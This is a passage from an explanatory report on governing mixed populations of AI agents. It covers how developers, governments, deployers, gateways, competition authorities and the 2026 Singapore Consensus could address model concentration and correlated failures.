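Brown and MacKay (2023), whom *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites, studied something a little closer to a capability gap. They found that when some sellers have faster pricing technology than others, all of them charge higher prices. One plausible reason is that a slow seller has little to gain from a price cut that a fast competitor can match at once. Speed is only one part of capability, but in this case unequal technology hurt customers. For agents that differ in general capability, Anthropic's Project Deal remains the closest thing to a field test.

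### Who could steer the mix

Developers have the most direct control over the mix, because they decide which levels exist, what each one costs and who can use it. The limited release of Mythos Preview shows that they can hold back a level for a time. They give up this control when they release a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Governments could restrict such releases. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have taken cheap models away from lawful users without removing the copies that attackers already had.

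Companies that deploy agents choose the model for each task. They can exclude risky steps from cost-based routing, pick a fallback from a different maker, and retest the whole system whenever they replace a model. But each company knows only its own agents. If ten manufacturers each supply one device in a hospital ward, none can tell whether the others chose the same model. Only the hospital could ask, and it would have to make disclosure a condition of purchase.

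Gateways have some of the information that individual companies lack. A gateway could warn its customers when one model carries most of the traffic, vary the default fallback between customers, or limit how many requests an agent can send. These measures address concentration and overload directly, without requiring anyone to use a weaker model. But a gateway earns money from traffic, so it may have little reason to discourage use of a popular model.

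Competition authorities can do less than the pricing experiments might suggest. *Who Leads and Who Collects* points out that antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and that two shops that buy pricing software independently haven't made one. An authority could still monitor margins in markets where every seller has adopted such software, as Assad and colleagues did. Requiring competitors to use models of different sizes would probably achieve little, judging by the laboratory evidence.

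The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which sets out principles for managing AI agents, comes closest to a guideline on mixed populations, but it doesn't call for different capability levels. Under its principle of multi-agent stability, developers should consider how errors spread and how failures correlate when systems share components, and those who deploy agents should test for behaviour that appears only when agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own tests. The national guidance it cites under this principle covers risks such as cascading failures, deadlock and overloaded resources, and the Consensus mentions no requirement in that guidance to vary capability.

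The principle's most relevant recommendation is to test across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. Such testing would cover the many applications that now depend on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. No single company could examine these applications alone. The testing would be just as necessary if each application also used a stronger model.
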